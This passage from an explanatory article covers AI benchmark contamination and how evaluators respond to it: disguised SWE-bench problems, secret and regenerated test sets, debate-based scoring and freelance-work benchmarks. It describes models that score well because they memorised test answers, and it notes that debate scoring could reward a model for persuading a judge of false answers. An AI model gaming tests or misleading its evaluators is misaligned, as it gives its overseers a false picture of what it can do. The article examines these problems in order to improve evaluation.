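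Some of the lost points may reflect useful knowledge rather than memorised answers. A programmer who has worked on a project for years also finds bugs faster because the names are familiar. In one example, an agent took 37 steps to fix a bug in the original code and 217 in the disguised version, but submitted the same fix. The original score was a fair guide to the agent's performance on that well-known project, but it would have overstated how easily the agent could handle a company's private code.

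The disguise might also have made the problems harder for anyone. To check, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 110 problems newer than GPT-5.4-mini, so the model couldn't have seen the solutions in training. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that lost familiarity explains the drop on the older problems, but a loss in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five problems, which chance could hide.

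Results for MMLU are broadly similar. "Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?" reports that rewriting 100 questions to refer to things indirectly lowered accuracy by an average of 7 points across six models. The drop was almost 20 points in law and ethics, but the figures for single subjects are rough because the 100 questions were split among six subjects. Indirect questions can also be harder to understand, so not all of the drop comes from memorisation.

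Drops of this size matter a great deal when leads are small, but they usually leave large differences in place. In Chen and colleagues' results, DeepSeek's model stayed far ahead of the two OpenAI models tested on all 500 problems. Those two models, which had been only 2.2 points apart, changed places.

Deliberate memorisation can distort a ranking much more. *CoEval* (2026) describes a very small model trained to memorise 200 public science questions. The model scored 100% on them, while GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions, GPT-4o mini scored 81% and the small model scored 74%. That seven-point gap could be due to chance, but the small model's 26-point fall is too large for that. A ranking is most reliable when all the leading models have had similar exposure to the test, because it raises their scores by similar amounts.

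Much of the rise in scores also reflects real ability. On ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Decoder reported, to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A change of setup can't explain this rise, and neither can memorised answers if ARC Prize kept its test games secret. Practice on the similar games that ARC Prize publishes could explain part of it.

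### Hidden and renewed tasks

The simplest defence against leaks is to keep the test secret. ARC Prize reports top scores only on puzzles it hasn't published, according to its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Secrecy is harder with commercial models, because a tester usually has to send the questions to the company's computers. ARC Prize calls the set it uses for GPT-6 Astra "semi-private" and also keeps a fully private set.

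Testers can also write new questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that generates problems automatically. Three leading models were much worse at guessing hidden answer options in these problems than in older benchmarks, as one would expect if the models had never seen the new problems.

New questions can bring new faults, however. When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Leaks were rarer there, and no model could recite a complete official fix. But leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After a later audit, OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken and withdrew its recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of an 80.3% score must come from broken ones.

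OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it criticises. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for retiring SWE-bench Verified, since leaked answers can make rivals, especially those with open-weight models, look better. But OpenAI published examples of leaks from its own model as well as others, and described a few of the faulty problems in enough detail for anyone to check. As with Cohere's investigation of Chatbot Arena, a competitor's self-interest led to a useful audit.

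Even when the questions are secret or new, a developer can specialise in the kind of task on the test. Truong and colleagues propose hiding the kinds of task as well, by having the evaluator choose tasks at random from an undisclosed collection. A developer who thinks mathematics and law are equally likely to come up will build the balanced model, with 0.71 in each, even if the evaluator has only mathematics tasks. The evaluator can thus encourage skills it doesn't know how to test.

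This works only while the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test. A developer who thinks mathematics has an 80% chance of appearing will build a model that scores 0.97 in mathematics and 0.24 in law. Its average is 0.61, about halfway between the specialised model's 0.5 and the balanced model's 0.71. Each round of testing also reveals something about the collection. Using more tasks makes the scores less noisy but reveals more.

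Simulations based on MMLU-Pro began with an evaluator who knew how to test only four of eight skills. The harm from specialisation kept growing over 200 rounds if the evaluator never corrected the gaps, but it peaked and then declined if the evaluator kept finding missing skills and adding tasks for them. In practice, adding tasks is slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. Secret tests are also harder for outsiders to audit, and people found the faults in both versions of SWE-bench because they could read the tasks.

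### Turning a test into a debate

Cao and Zhao propose reusing old questions in a form that makes memorised answers less useful. One model receives the official answer and defends it, while another proposes and defends a different answer. A third model, which isn't given the official answer, judges the debate. Every pair of models debates each question twice, swapping sides, and the model with the most wins ranks highest.

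The version of Llama 3.1 that had memorised the 50 questions scored 32 points higher than the original on the ordinary test but showed no visible gain in debate. It won 46% of its debates against the original and 16% against DeepSeek V3, a much stronger model, compared with the original's 17%. Cao and Zhao say it performed worse, but each figure comes from about 100 debates, too few to distinguish 46% from 50%. Across 11 models, the debate ranking was similar to the ranking by ordinary accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

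The format makes memorisation less useful because the defender already has the answer. But it also brings back a judge, who can make mistakes. Half of a model's debates require it to argue against the official answer, so when that answer is right, the model earns a point by persuading the judge of something false. Training a model to do well on this test would therefore partly train it to mislead. Counting only the debates in which a model defends the official answer would remove that incentive, and in Cao and Zhao's results it would not have changed the order of the top nine models. The judge might still prefer persuasive arguments to correct ones, as Cao and Zhao acknowledge.

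### Measuring paid work

An evaluator can also choose tasks closer to the goal. For GDPval, another of OpenAI's benchmarks, experts privately write tasks from their own fields, and trained reviewers grade the whole result instead of running an automatic test. This costs much more, but OpenAI considers it increasingly necessary.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects in which reviewers judge the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

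GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted setup but did acceptable work on only about a fifth of the freelance projects. A nearly perfect score on puzzle games is therefore a poor guide to how much paid work a model can do. But the best freelance score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, which would be hard to explain if developers had only been learning to pass tests.

The freelance projects are still a proxy. They include only jobs that a client can describe in writing and send to a stranger, which leaves out work that depends on knowing an organisation or dealing with colleagues. Reviewers may also miss a fault that the client would discover a month later. As companies begin to advertise their scores on the index, they will have the same reasons to specialise in its kinds of project as they had to specialise in Python repairs. But a model trained to do better on freelance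 projects would at least be learning to do work that clients pay for.
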